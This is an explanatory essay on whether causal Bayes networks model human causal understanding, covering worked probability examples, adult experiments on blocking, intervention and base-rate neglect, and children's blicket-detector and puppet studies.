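# Is human conceptual understanding well modeled as a causal Bayes network?

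## What does it mean to say that people think with a causal Bayes network?

A causal Bayes network is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with a probability for each variable given its direct causes. Computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers devised these networks to reason under uncertainty, and since about 2000 many psychologists have proposed them as a model of how people understand the world. Whether the proposal is true matters to psychology because knowledge in this form would explain how a person can predict the result of an action that nobody has tried. It also matters to AI alignment, the research that aims to make AI systems do what people intend, because some proposals for translating an AI's knowledge into human terms assume that people reason over such a network.

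### A network for fever

Suppose a doctor believes that a certain virus and a certain bacterium can each cause fever. Her network has three true-or-false variables: V (the patient has the virus), B (the patient has the bacterium) and F (the patient has a fever). One arrow runs from V to F and another from B to F.

*A theory of causal learning in children* (Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues, 2004) defines an arrow from X to Y as meaning that, with the other variables held fixed at some values, changing X from outside would change the probability of Y. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) notes that an arrow only allows for an influence, while a missing arrow rules one out, which makes a missing arrow the stronger claim. The doctor has drawn no arrow between V and B, so she holds that neither infection causes the other.

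The arrows cannot form a loop. Much of economics and biology involves feedback loops, which modelers usually handle by using a separate variable for each point in time. For example, income this month affects spending next month, which affects later income, so the graph has no cycle.

The network fixes a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of values. The rules of probability always permit one to write

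P(V, B, F) = P(V) × P(B | V) × P(F | V, B)

where the bar means "given". Because the doctor's network has no link between V and B, the middle factor shrinks to P(B):

P(V, B, F) = P(V) × P(B) × P(F | V, B)

In general, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. These probabilities need to be conditioned only on direct causes because of the Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything that is not its direct or indirect effect, once its direct causes are known.

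With three variables, a network needs only slightly fewer numbers than a full table of the joint distribution, but the difference grows quickly as variables are added. *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia entry that Pearl wrote in 1997 (Pearl, 2011), gives an example with five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement, and wetness makes the pavement slippery. If each variable has two values, the full table needs 31 numbers and the network needs 11.

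### The arithmetic of two causes

A common rule for combining the two infections is the noisy-OR, in which each cause can produce the effect independently with its own probability. The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. The noisy-OR also requires fewer probabilities. With ten possible causes, it requires eleven instead of the usual 1,024, one for each combination of causes.

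Suppose each infection has a base rate of 0.33 and a causal strength of 0.67, and other causes, such as heatstroke, produce fever with probability 0.20. A patient with neither infection has a fever with probability 0.20. A patient with one infection has no fever only if both the infection and the other causes fail to produce it, so the probability of fever is 1 − (0.80 × 0.33) = 0.736. With both infections, it is 1 − (0.80 × 0.33 × 0.33) = 0.913. Multiplying each probability by the group's share of patients, calculated from the base rates, gives the share of all patients who are in that group and have a fever.

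| Virus | Bacterium | Share of patients | Fever in this group | Share with this state and fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.109 | 0.913 | 0.099 |
| yes | no | 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.221 | 0.736 | 0.163 |
| no | yes | 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.221 | 0.736 | 0.163 |
| no | no | 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.449 | 0.200 | 0.090 |

The last column adds up to 0.515, the overall probability of fever. To answer any diagnostic question, we pick the rows that fit the evidence, then divide the total probability of those with the virus by the total probability of all the rows picked.

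- Given fever alone: (0.099 + 0.163) / 0.515 ≈ 0.51.
- Given fever and the bacterium: 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.163) ≈ 0.38.
- Given fever and no bacterium: 0.163 / (0.163 + 0.090) ≈ 0.64.

These are normative values, the probabilities obtained by calculating correctly on the stated network. The fall from 0.51 to 0.38 is an example of explaining away, in which learning that one cause of an observed effect was present lowers belief in another. If the doctor hadn't known about the fever, a positive test for the bacterium would have left her belief in the virus at its base rate of 0.33. Once she knows about both the fever and the bacterium, her belief in the virus is still a little above that rate, at 0.38, because fever is more likely with both infections than with only one.

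Explaining away depends on the rule for combining causes as much as on the arrows. If the graph stays the same but the two germs cause fever only when they occur together, again with strength 0.67, the probability of the virus given fever is 0.48, and learning that the bacterium is present raises it to 0.64. Ambuehl and colleagues give the general condition for explaining away, which is that one cause must matter less for the effect when the other is already present. In the original example, the virus multiplies the probability of fever by 3.7 in a patient without the bacterium (0.736 / 0.20) and by only 1.2 in a patient with it (0.913 / 0.736). An experimenter who expects people to explain away therefore has to be sure that they see the causes as substitutes.

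### Chains and common causes

The fever network is a common effect, in which two causes share one effect. The other two basic structures are the chain, in which a cause acts through a middle variable, and the common cause, in which one cause has two effects. Gopnik and colleagues illustrate both with someone who sleeps badly after drinking wine. Parties might lead the person to drink wine, which then causes insomnia, forming a chain. Or parties might lead the person to drink wine and, independently of the wine, keep them awake through excitement, which would make parties a common cause.

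Some invented figures show how the common cause works. Suppose there is a party on 30% of evenings. The person drinks wine on 80% of party evenings and 20% of the others, and sleeps badly after 60% of party evenings and 10% of the others. Across all evenings, wine looks harmful because insomnia follows 42% of evenings with wine and only 15% of those without. But among party evenings, the figure is 60% with or without wine. Wine predicts insomnia only because it predicts a party, so once someone knows there was a party, learning about the wine doesn't help them predict insomnia. In other words, the party screens off wine from insomnia. A person who accepts this network and knows there was a party, but still expects a worse night on hearing about the wine, has committed a Markov violation, which is a judgment that treats variables as related when the network makes them independent.

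In the chain, once we know whether the person drank wine, knowing whether they went to a party tells us nothing more about their sleep. The two stories therefore predict different patterns, and we could use a careful diary to tell them apart. But the diary would not let us distinguish the common-cause story from another chain, in which drinking wine leads the person to go to parties and parties cause insomnia, because both imply the same independences. In general, we cannot use observation alone to distinguish two networks that have the same links (ignoring direction) and the same places where two unlinked causes share an effect.

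### Cutting the arrows

Intervention, which means setting a variable from outside the network, does distinguish such networks. It removes the arrows into the variable, because the variable's usual causes no longer determine its value, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In the product formula, we drop the factor for that variable and fix its value in the other factors. Pearl writes this operation as "do".

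Suppose a friend tosses a coin each evening to decide whether the person drinks. If the party is the common cause of drinking and insomnia, the coin toss removes the arrow from party to wine, and insomnia follows 25% of evenings (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) whether or not the person drinks. In that case, the earlier contrast between 42% and 15%, which came from evenings when the person chose whether to drink, doesn't show what giving up wine would achieve.

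In the doctor's case, too, seeing a fever raises the probability of the virus from 0.33 to 0.51. But if she gives the patient a drug that guarantees a fever, both arrows into F disappear and the probability of the virus stays at 0.33. Similarly, in Pearl's example, someone who finds a sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry, but not if they have just switched it on themselves. Seeing and doing agree for a variable with no causes in the network, because it has no incoming arrows to remove. The probability of fever is 0.79 both in a patient who has caught the virus and in a volunteer whom a researcher has infected, compared with 0.38 in people without it.

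### From reading to reasoning

The idea was partly psychological from the start. By Pearl's account, Bayesian networks date from the late 1970s and were first used to model reading, in which people combine expectations about meaning with visual evidence. Kinney's *Causal Structures for Evidential Reasoning*, an introduction to Pearl's classic 1986 paper, describes the puzzle behind that paper. A person who sees a cloudy sky immediately and easily raises her estimate of the chance of rain, although probability theory makes such updating look laborious.

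Pearl's 1985 paper for the Cognitive Science Society, *Bayesian Networks*, had already proposed the networks as a model of human inference. Pearl observed that people judge small groups of related propositions quickly and reliably but struggle with long conjunctions, which suggests that they do not store a giant table of joint probabilities. They also hesitate to put a number on the probability of A given B, yet readily say whether A and B are dependent once C is known. Pearl concluded that judgments of dependence are more basic than numbers, and that a graph could represent the underlying structure of what people know. He also proposed that people reason by using this graph, with each variable acting as a simple processor that exchanges messages with its neighbours until the degrees of belief stop changing.

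A second line came from the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, whose book *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993) showed how to recover causal graphs from statistical data. They were interested in scientific method. Psychologists had their own theories of causal thinking, including the causal-model theory of Waldmann and Holyoak (1992), which holds that people use assumptions about causal structure to interpret correlations. Waldmann et al. (2008), in *Causal learning in rats and humans*, point out that causal Bayes networks, by contrast, began as a rational tool for scientific discovery and only later became a hypothesis about minds. That hypothesis needed its own evidence, because a tool can work well for scientists without describing how people think.

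Morris, Cork and Neapolitan made a strong version of the claim. In *The Cognitive Processing of Causal Knowledge* (an older conference paper, put online in 2013), they argued from psychological studies of explaining away that people reach the same judgments as the algorithms for Bayesian networks. Gopnik and colleagues, including Glymour, brought the formalism into the study of child development and were more cautious. They proposed that children build "causal maps" of the world and that the formalism offers a clear way to understand these maps. Children's learning, they suggested, "may involve" computations similar to those for causal networks, perhaps in limited and heuristic versions.

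### Three things the claim could mean

The claim that a causal network models human understanding well can be about people's answers, what they store, or how they calculate. The agreement that Morris and colleagues reported, Gopnik's maps and Pearl's processors involve different hypotheses, and a result that refutes one may not refute another.

On the weakest reading, **matching**, a person's answers match those that some network would give. How strict this is depends on the questions. Any coherent set of probabilities over a fixed list of variables fits some network, because one can always draw an arrow from each variable to every later one, so that the network assumes no independence between variables. So if the questions are only about observations, and the experimenter has not fixed the arrows in advance, only incoherent answers count against matching. For example, suppose someone is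 told that a patient has a fever, and puts the probability of the virus at 0.38 if the bacterium is present and 0.64 if it is absent. Given the fever alone, their answer must lie between these two numbers, so 0.70 would fit no network.

Questions about interventions make the test harder to pass. In a 2025 experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues review, Ambuehl and Huang let participants interact with a system of three two-valued variables for 100 rounds, then asked what they believed the effect of every possible intervention would be. They compared the answers with the predictions of every possible network, each fitted to the data. They also allowed for mixtures of networks, because a person unsure which of two networks is right might average their predictions. The answers were about three times closer to the best mixture than random answers would have been. Much of the variation remained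 unexplained, so the experiment gives fairly good support for matching as an approximation but poor support for anything stricter.

Even if a causal Bayes network matched people's judgments perfectly, the match would not show what produced them. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) fitted noisy-OR networks of the same shape as the fever example to the judgments of people and of 30 language models. Of the language models, 27 showed explaining away. Nobody had built a causal graph into them, and the fitted parameters summarise their answers without showing whether anything inside them corresponds to a variable or an arrow. The parameters fitted to people's judgments don't show this about people either.

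**Storage.** A stronger reading is that the mind stores a lasting representation whose parts correspond to variables and arrows, and uses the same one for different tasks. Gopnik and colleagues compare it to the map of an animal that has learned a maze by one route and can still find its way from a new starting point, because it knows the layout and not just a series of turns. A person with a stored causal network should be able to learn by watching and then choose sensible actions. If she changes her mind about one link, only the answers that depend on that link should change.

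It would be evidence against storage if a person's predictions, diagnoses and plans about the same variables each required a different network, or if the network a person seems to use changed with the form of the question. There are hints of the second. Ambuehl and Huang also asked their participants to draw the causal relations, and the drawings predicted neither their choices nor the probabilities they had given. This is weak evidence, because people may not read arrows as a statistician does, and may not mean anything by leaving one out. Written explanations are not much more reliable. When two research assistants turned people's written explanations of inflation into graphs, they produced exactly the same graph 51% of the time, and only 21% of the time when one assistant's graph contained an indirect effect.

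Pearl took an intermediate position in his 1997 entry. He suggested that people store fragments, such as one about seasons and rain and another about wet pavements, and assemble them into a network only when a problem requires it. Someone who does this might build different networks from the same fragments on different days, so inconsistency would count against this version only if it appeared within the fragments.

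**Calculation.** The most demanding reading adds that the mind calculates correctly on the network it has. Evidence against this would be a person who demonstrably holds the fever network, including its numbers, but gives answers other than 0.51, 0.38 and 0.64. Someone who moves from 0.51 to 0.47 on hearing about the bacterium is wrong only about the size of the change, but someone who moves up to 0.60 has misunderstood the structure. Nobody could defend the claim that people calculate exactly on large networks. Inference in general networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every network as the number of variables grows, and computers often approximate the answer by random sampling. With only three variables, the difficulty of the calculation is a much weaker explanation for errors.

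Storage and calculation are hard to test separately because a wrong answer can come from either. The person who raises her estimate of the virus to 0.60 when she hears about the bacterium may be calculating badly on the doctor's network. Or she may believe that a bacterial infection weakens the body and lets viruses in. Her network would then have an extra arrow from B to V, and her arithmetic may be correct. To tell which, the experimenter has to find out separately what she thinks causes what, or ask her enough different questions that correct calculation on any single network could not produce all her wrong answers.

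## Which causal judgments do adults get right?

The most informative experiments on adults give two groups the same observations but different beliefs about what causes what, so any difference in their answers must come from those beliefs. Psychologists designed many of these experiments to test causal networks against associative learning, the theory that people and animals learn how strongly events go together but not which causes which. In *Beyond the Information Given*, Waldmann, Hagmayer and Blaisdell (2006) argue that someone who had learned only associations could not distinguish causes from mere correlates, predicting effects from diagnosing causes, or the results of observing an event from the results of producing it.

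### Causes compete and effects do not

In the best-known associative theory, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, learning depends on surprise. After each trial, the strength V of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

where λ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, ΣV is the combined strength of the cues present, and α and β are learning rates. The equation explains a finding in rats called blocking. A rat first learns that a tone precedes a shock, and then hears the tone and sees a light together before each shock. It shows little fear of the light alone, because the tone already predicted the shock, leaving λ − ΣV at zero and the light with nothing to gain.

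Waldmann and Holyoak (1992), in *Predictive and Diagnostic Learning Within Causal Models*, ran a blocking experiment with 24 students in Frankfurt. The students read descriptions of people, answered yes or no, and received feedback. Half believed they were diagnosing a disease whose virus alters people's appearance. The others believed they were predicting whether a person's appearance would provoke a new emotional response in observers. In the first 48 trials, "yes" was correct for everyone with pale skin and nobody else. In the next 96, every pale person was also underweight. Both groups saw the same words and pressed the same keys, so the equation predicts that low weight should gain no strength in either group.

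The students then rated each feature from −10 to 10, as an effect of the disease or as a cause of the response. The published test statistics imply that low weight scored about 10 points below pale skin when the features were possible causes, but only about 3 points below when they were possible effects. A causal network explains the difference. A virus can make people both pale and thin, and the students saw both signs every time. But they never saw a thin person with normal skin, so they couldn't tell whether low weight provokes the response by itself. Most students who rated the features as causes pointed this out unprompted. They also rated low weight above features that had nothing to do with the response, which makes sense if they were unsure about low weight and sure about the others. The Rescorla-Wagner equation gives both low weight and the unrelated features a strength of zero.

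The asymmetry disappeared when 20 other students rated how well each feature predicted the outcome. Low weight now scored about 4 points below pale skin on a ten-point scale, with no reliable difference between the groups. Waldmann and Holyoak suggested that the students making diagnoses had thought of other reasons for being underweight, which would make it a poorer sign of the virus. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, then tested it with unfamiliar material. Another 24 students learned about buttons in a bank that either switched on an alarm or lit up when the alarm was on. The gap was about 5 points when the buttons were causes and 1 point when they were effects.

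These experiments were small, and other researchers disputed them. *Causal order does not affect cue selection in human associative learning* (Shanks and Lopez, 1996) identified flaws in the procedure and concluded from three new experiments that causal order makes no difference. *Competition Among Causes But Not Effects in Predictive and Diagnostic Learning* (Waldmann, 2000) found the asymmetry again in four more experiments. Waldmann and Walker later found that it was clearest when the task made few demands and the cover story conveyed the causal structure convincingly. This could explain the conflicting results, and it suggests that adults can learn in terms of causes and effects but don't always do so.

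### Seeing and doing

A person who reasons with a causal network should treat an event that someone prevented differently from one that simply failed to happen, because only prevention cuts the network's arrows into the event. In *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, Sloman and Lagnado (2002) asked 238 students in Texas to reason about abstract events. Half of them read that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D occurred. The question was whether A would have occurred if B had not. Treating B's absence as a clue gives a reason to doubt A, but imagining that someone prevented B does not. In this group, 79% said that A would still have occurred, compared with 36% of the other students, who read the same relations as "if A then B" statements with no mention of causes.

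The wording of the question also matters. In a simpler problem, 78 students at Brown University read that component A of a rocket causes component B to operate. When asked to suppose that B was not operating, 68% thought that A would still work. When asked to suppose that B was prevented from operating, 89% did. Presumably some students took B's not operating as a sign that A had failed. Almost nobody thought that B would work without A, and a mere association between the two components would not explain this asymmetry.

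These students were reasoning from statements, and it is harder to predict the result of an action after only watching. In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) told 48 students about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Half read that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan. The others read that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan. Everyone then studied the same 20 animals. Eight had high levels of all three substances, eight had normal levels, and four were exceptions to the pattern.

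The students estimated how many of 20 new animals would have high xanthan. Under either network, an animal whose blood test shows high sonin has a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 probability of high xanthan, so the answer is about 16. The predictions differ if a doctor raises sonin by injection. The answer is still about 16 in the chain, but in the common-cause network injected sonin is not evidence about pixin, so xanthan stays at its base rate of 10 in 20. The table shows the students' average answers, with the normative values in brackets.

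| What happened to sonin | Common cause | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| A test found it high | 14.8 (16) | 13.7 (16) |
| A test found it normal | 3.3 (4) | 3.1 (4) |
| An injection raised it | 9.0 (10) | 14.0 (16) |
| An injection lowered it | 6.3 (10) | 3.1 (4) |

An associative theory in which people keep separate records of what they have watched and what they have done does not explain these answers. The students had never injected a chimpanzee, so they had no record of doing it. They also can't simply have reused what they learned by watching, because both groups had watched the same animals but gave different answers about raising sonin.

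The average answers are closer to correct than many of the individual ones. The 9.0 in the table has a standard deviation of 5.9, so many students were far from 10, and an average near 10 could also come from people who guess "half" when they are unsure. To test this, Waldmann and Hagmayer gave 32 students data about a bacterium that gives dogs both stomach trouble and antibodies. In the data, either 80% or 20% of the dogs had the infection. If a drug causes stomach trouble in 20 new dogs, the number with antibodies should be 15 in the first case and 5 in the second. The students estimated 13.3 and 8.3. The correct answers are the same for a drug that cures the trouble, but the estimates fell to 9.0 and 5.9. So the students used the base rate, but their answers differed between the two cases by only about 40% as much as they should have. Some students probably answered as if they had merely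 observed the dogs' condition. When a final experiment varied causal strength instead, the estimates about drugs shifted in the right direction, but barely enough to pass a one-tailed test.

### A cause for false positives

People often make a worse error with numbers in the mammogram problem. In one version, 1% of women have breast cancer, 80% of these women test positive, and 15% of women without cancer also test positive. People have to work out how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of these test positive, as do 1,485 of the 9,900 without cancer, so the probability is 80 / 1,565, or 5.1%. Many people instead answer 80%, or subtract 15 from 80 and answer 65%. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect because it leaves out how rare the disease is.

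Krynski (2006), in *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning*, the thesis behind his 2007 article with Joshua Tenenbaum, attributes people's errors to the 15% false-positive rate. He argues that people first build a causal network and then try to fit each number into it. A network with one arrow from cancer to a positive test has a place for the 1% and the 80%, but none for positive tests with no apparent cause. Krynski therefore wrote a version of the problem in which 30% of women have a benign cyst and half of those women test positive. This also gives 15%, but the cysts now explain those positive tests.

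Of the 30 MIT undergraduates who read about cysts, 11 gave the correct answer and one neglected the base rate. Of the 29 who read the standard wording, 4 were correct and 7 neglected the base rate. (If the causes combine by a noisy-OR, the exact answer for the cyst version is 5.3%, because a woman with cancer may also have a cyst.) In an easier version that Krynski gave to students and airport passengers, naming the cysts raised correct answers from 16 of 76 to 31 of 79 and cut base-rate neglect from 19 people to 3.

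He found the same with another classic problem. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and the rest are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a cab in an accident was blue. The probability that it was blue is 41%. Two of 23 students got this right when the witness's errors came from poor eyesight, and 11 of 24 did when the errors came from faded paint that made some cabs look the wrong color.

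Associative theories don't explain why the cysts matter, since a positive test goes with cancer equally often in both versions. Neither does the older idea that people ignore base rates which seem causally irrelevant, because both versions state the rate of cancer in the same way. But the cyst version also supplied different numbers, which may have made the problem easier. In *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?*, McNair and Feeney (2014) gave both groups the same statistics and changed only whether the false positives had a cause. Among 64 people who had to remember a pattern of dots while they reasoned, a named cause halved base-rate neglect but did not produce more correct answers. In a second experiment without the dots, people who had to produce their own estimates came within five percentage points of the correct answer on 24% of problems with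 a named cause and 11% of those without. Only 4% and 2% of answers, respectively, were exactly right. When McNair and Feeney closely repeated Krynski's problem, the cysts helped again, but fewer people were correct than at MIT, which they suggest is because the populations differ. A causal explanation therefore seems more reliable at keeping people from ignoring the base rate than at getting them to the right number.

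Asking people about repeated tests checks the theory in a way that depends less on arithmetic. If a cyst caused one false positive, it will probably cause another, so a second positive result should raise the estimated chance of cancer only a little. If the first error was random, a second positive result is much better evidence of cancer. *The role of causal models in multiple judgments under uncertainty* (Hayes, Hawkins and colleagues, 2014) found that people's estimates changed less over repeated observations when the false positives had a causal explanation, and that people treated unexplained false positives as random.

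Without such a prompt, people think of alternative causes more readily when they reason from effect to cause (diagnosis) than from cause to effect (prediction). Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman showed this in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (2010) with medical professionals judging psychiatric cases and undergraduates judging everyday ones. In the earlier fever example, someone who considers only the virus will put an infected patient's chance of fever at 0.67 instead of 0.79. Participants made this kind of error in prediction but took other causes into account in diagnosis. This is a problem for the idea that a person stores one network and calculates correctly on it, because both judgments need the same arrows and numbers.

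### Judging whether a link exists

People often want to know whether one thing causes another at all. The simplest measure of the evidence is ΔP, the probability of the effect when the candidate cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent. The Rescorla-Wagner equation converges to this value given enough trials with a single candidate cause.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed a measure called causal support. It compares a network in which only background causes produce the effect with one that adds an arrow from the candidate cause, which combines with the background by a noisy-OR. Causal support is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the data under the two networks, each averaged over all possible causal strengths.

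Suppose the candidate cause is a drug and the effect is a headache. If all strengths are equally likely beforehand, the calculation gives these ratios:

| Headaches with the drug | Headaches without it | ΔP | Evidence about a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 in favor |
| 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 | about 3,000 to 1 in favor |
| 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 1.4 to 1 in favor |
| 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 9 to 1 against |

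ΔP is the same for the first two rows, although sixteen patients are much better evidence than two. It is also the same for the last two rows. But if everyone has a headache anyway, the data can't show whether the drug causes headaches, whereas in the last row the drug had eight chances to cause a headache and caused none.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that causal support accounted for several existing sets of human judgments better than either ΔP or causal power, the psychologist Patricia Cheng's estimate of how often a cause produces its effect when nothing else has already done so. This suggests that people treat whether a link exists and how strong it is as separate questions. The evidence against associative learning is weaker here than in the experiments on seeing and doing. A Rescorla-Wagner learner partway through training would also give different ratings to the rows that ΔP scores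 the same, so the argument depends on how closely each model fits people's ratings.

### Working out the arrows

In the experiments on seeing and doing, the experimenter gave participants the arrows. People do much worse when they have to find the arrows themselves. Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003) showed people data from chains, common causes and common effects, without clues such as the order of events. According to Waldmann and Hagmayer's summary, learners who only watched had some success, and learners who could intervene did somewhat better but were still far from ideal.

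Correlations alone can't always identify the right network, but people also miss structure that the data do reveal. In *Learning Causal Structure*, Lagnado and Sloman (2002) found that people who observed a causal chain tended to treat its causes as independent and so chose the wrong network, while people who intervened did better.

In two experiments, *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) found that the advantage of intervening comes from timing, not from the better data that interventions provide. A person who acts and then sees something change can guess that the action caused the change, without comparing probabilities. Krynski's thesis found that people learn a causal relation faster when the delay between cause and effect varies less. He argues that short delays help mainly because they vary less than long ones.

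Waldmann and Hagmayer think that people's poor learning from correlations alone matters little in practice. They argue that in almost every real situation, people already have some idea of the direction of causation from timing, instruction, their own actions or similar cases, and use data mainly to estimate base rates and causal strengths. This fits the adult experiments well, but it means that a theory of how people use causal networks leaves much of how they acquire them to be explained by other kinds of knowledge.

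People who do revise a network seem to do it piecemeal. With four variables there are 543 possible networks without loops, and an ideal learner would keep a probability for each. Bramley and colleagues, in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2017), proposed that people instead hold a single network in mind and change it one link at a time as evidence arrives, and three experiments supported this account. Such a learner can get stuck with a network that no single change would improve, and two people who see the same evidence in a different order may end up with different networks.

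## Do children learn causal networks?

Adults already know a good deal about how causes work when they meet a new system, but young children must acquire that knowledge. The psychologist Jean Piaget believed that preschoolers did not yet think in causal terms. In 2004, Gopnik and colleagues argued that children as young as two work out causal structure from data, and that their learning fits the mathematics of causal Bayes networks.

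Gopnik and colleagues compare the child's problem to vision. The eye receives a flat image, and the visual system can recover a three-dimensional scene from it only by making assumptions about how objects produce images. A child sees which events go together and has to work out what causes what. Some helpful assumptions concern particular kinds of events, such as the assumption that one ball has to touch another to move it. Others, such as the Markov condition and faithfulness, are formal and apply to any events. Faithfulness is the assumption that when variables are independent, it is because of the way the arrows run and not because two influences happen to cancel out. Gopnik and colleagues propose that children use formal assumptions unconsciously, which would explain how they learn that remote controls turn on televisions.

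Gopnik and colleagues deny that children have "little graphs in their heads" and leave open how the brain carries out the computations. But if children do store causal maps, they should be able to invent actions they have never seen anyone perform.

### The blicket detector

Much of the evidence comes from the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. The experimenter tells the child that these blocks are "blickets" and that blickets make the machine go. Children can't identify a blicket by its appearance, and a hidden assistant actually controls the box. The first studies, reported in *Detecting blickets* (2000), showed that two- to four-year-olds could group objects by whether they seemed to activate the machine.

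Gopnik, Sobel, Schulz and Glymour (2001) then tested screening off with three- and four-year-olds. In one task, block A lit the machine by itself, block B did not, and the two together lit it twice. In a second task, the experimenter used one block at a time. A lit the machine all three times, while B failed once and then lit it twice. So in both tasks, the machine lit up on all three of A's turns and on two of B's three, and a child who merely counted would give the same answers in both. But the children called B a blicket 41% of the time in the first task and 81.5% in the second, while almost always calling A a blicket. In the first task, A screens off B, because adding B makes no difference once A is on the machine.

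The 41% is high for a block that did nothing, perhaps because young children tend to answer "yes". When 30-month-olds had to choose one block, they chose A 78% of the time in the first task and 47% of the time in the second.

Another experiment with three- and four-year-olds tested whether they could use this knowledge in a new way. Block B failed to light the machine, and block A lit it. The experimenter then added B while the machine kept playing and asked, "Can you make it stop?" None of the children had seen anyone stop the machine by removing a block, but 75% took off A and left B. When B had also lit the machine by itself, half removed both blocks at once. The children's choice of which blocks to remove is better evidence of causal knowledge than their use of the word "blicket", which they might have only associated with the music.

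### A block that nobody tested alone

Suppose two new blocks, A and B, light the machine together, and then A lights it alone. In the Rescorla-Wagner equation, a cue changes strength only on trials where it is present, so the trial with A alone should not change the strength of B. If learners instead become less likely to think that B lights the machine, psychologists call the result backwards blocking, because the trial with A alone comes after the trials with both blocks.

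Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik (2004) found it in three- and four-year-olds. When A failed to light the machine by itself, the children always called B a blicket. When A succeeded, they called B a blicket only 31% of the time. When asked to make the machine go, the children put B on by itself 84% of the time if A had failed and 19% of the time if A had succeeded.

In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues analyse this as a choice between four networks, with an arrow to the machine from A, from B, from both or from neither. They assume that the machine lights up if and only if at least one blicket is on it, and that each block has the same prior chance of being a blicket. Bayes' rule multiplies each network's prior probability by the probability of the observation under that network, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Because the machine is perfectly reliable,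 each observation simply rules out the networks it contradicts. The calculation below assumes that 2 blocks in 12 are blickets.

| Which blocks are blickets | At the start | After A and B light the machine together | After A lights it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25/36 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 5/36 | 5/11 | 5/6 |
| Only B | 5/36 | 5/11 | 0 |
| Both | 1/36 | 1/11 | 1/6 |

The probability that B is a blicket is the sum of the last two rows. It starts at 17%, rises to 55% when the blocks light the machine together, and falls back to 17% when A lights it alone. A is now certain to be a blicket, so the trials with both blocks are no longer evidence about B. If 10 blocks in 12 are blickets, the same steps give 83%, 86% and 83%. If A had failed to light the machine alone, B would be certain to be a blicket with either proportion of blickets.

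Sobel and his colleagues tested this prediction by first showing children that either 2 or 10 of 12 blocks worked. Sobel (2011) reports that four-year-olds then called B a blicket about 20% of the time when blickets were rare and 80% when they were common, while three-year-olds did so about 80% of the time in both cases. In a version for adults, Griffiths and colleagues asked 60 students to rate the chance that a pencil contained "super lead", using five different base rates. The students' average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the model's predictions, with no parameters adjusted to fit the ratings.

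The three-year-olds may have failed because they did not understand the machine. Griffiths and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Sobel and Munro in which children used base rates only if they knew that the machine responds to blickets. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any child who answers wrongly may have lacked some background knowledge.

### Puppets and gears

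With a blicket detector, the blocks are obviously the possible causes and the light is the effect. Gopnik and colleagues removed this clue by using two puppets, X and Y, that moved up and down together. They told 16 four-year-olds that one "special" puppet always made the other move. The experimenter then moved Y by hand, and X stayed still. An intervention on Y cuts only the arrows into Y, so if Y were the special puppet, X would have moved too. X must therefore be the special puppet, and the children chose it 78% of the time. In a control group, the experimenter put a rock in front of Y instead of moving Y, and the children chose X 31% of the time.

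A child could reach this answer by ruling out Y and naming the only puppet left. In a second experiment, the experimenter therefore told 32 children that special puppets "almost always" make others move, and asked about each puppet separately. Half the children saw the same events as before. The other half saw the experimenter move puppet U on all six trials, and puppet V move with it on five. Y and U each moved without the other puppet in its pair once in six trials, so they predicted that puppet's movement equally well. But 10 of 16 children consistently denied that Y was special, while only 1 of 16 denied that U was. An associative rule that treats all movements alike cannot explain this difference.

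Some children could also infer an unobserved cause, or latent variable. In a preliminary study with 16 children, moving either of two puppets by hand left the other still, but at other times the two moved together. No network containing only the two puppets fits these events. Nine children offered another cause, such as the experimenter's hands, and five still named a puppet. When only one puppet had failed to move the other, all 16 had named a puppet. The hidden experimenter was an easy cause to think of, so the study doesn't show that children would propose a kind of cause they had never encountered.

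In *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions* (2007), Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour used a toy with a switch and two interlocking gears, A and B. Turning on the switch made both gears spin at once, so timing didn't show what caused what. One gear might push the other, the switch might turn each gear separately, or each gear might need the other. To find out, the experimenter turned off the switch, removed one gear, and turned the switch back on to see whether the other gear would spin. If A spins without B but B doesn't spin without A, then A pushes B.

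The children were between three and a half and five and a half years old. In three groups totalling 54 children, 65% to 86% chose the correct one of three pictures, depending on the group and the arrangement. Another 16 children saw the gears but not the position of the switch, so they couldn't tell whether a gear had stopped because its partner was missing or because the power was off. Their choices did not differ reliably from guessing.

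The children did best when each gear needed the other. If each gear is one variable, there are arrows in both directions between them, and a causal Bayes network can't contain such a loop. We can remove the loop by adding variables for whether each gear is on its peg. But we can't tell from the children's success whether they represented the toy this way or simply as two gears that push each other.

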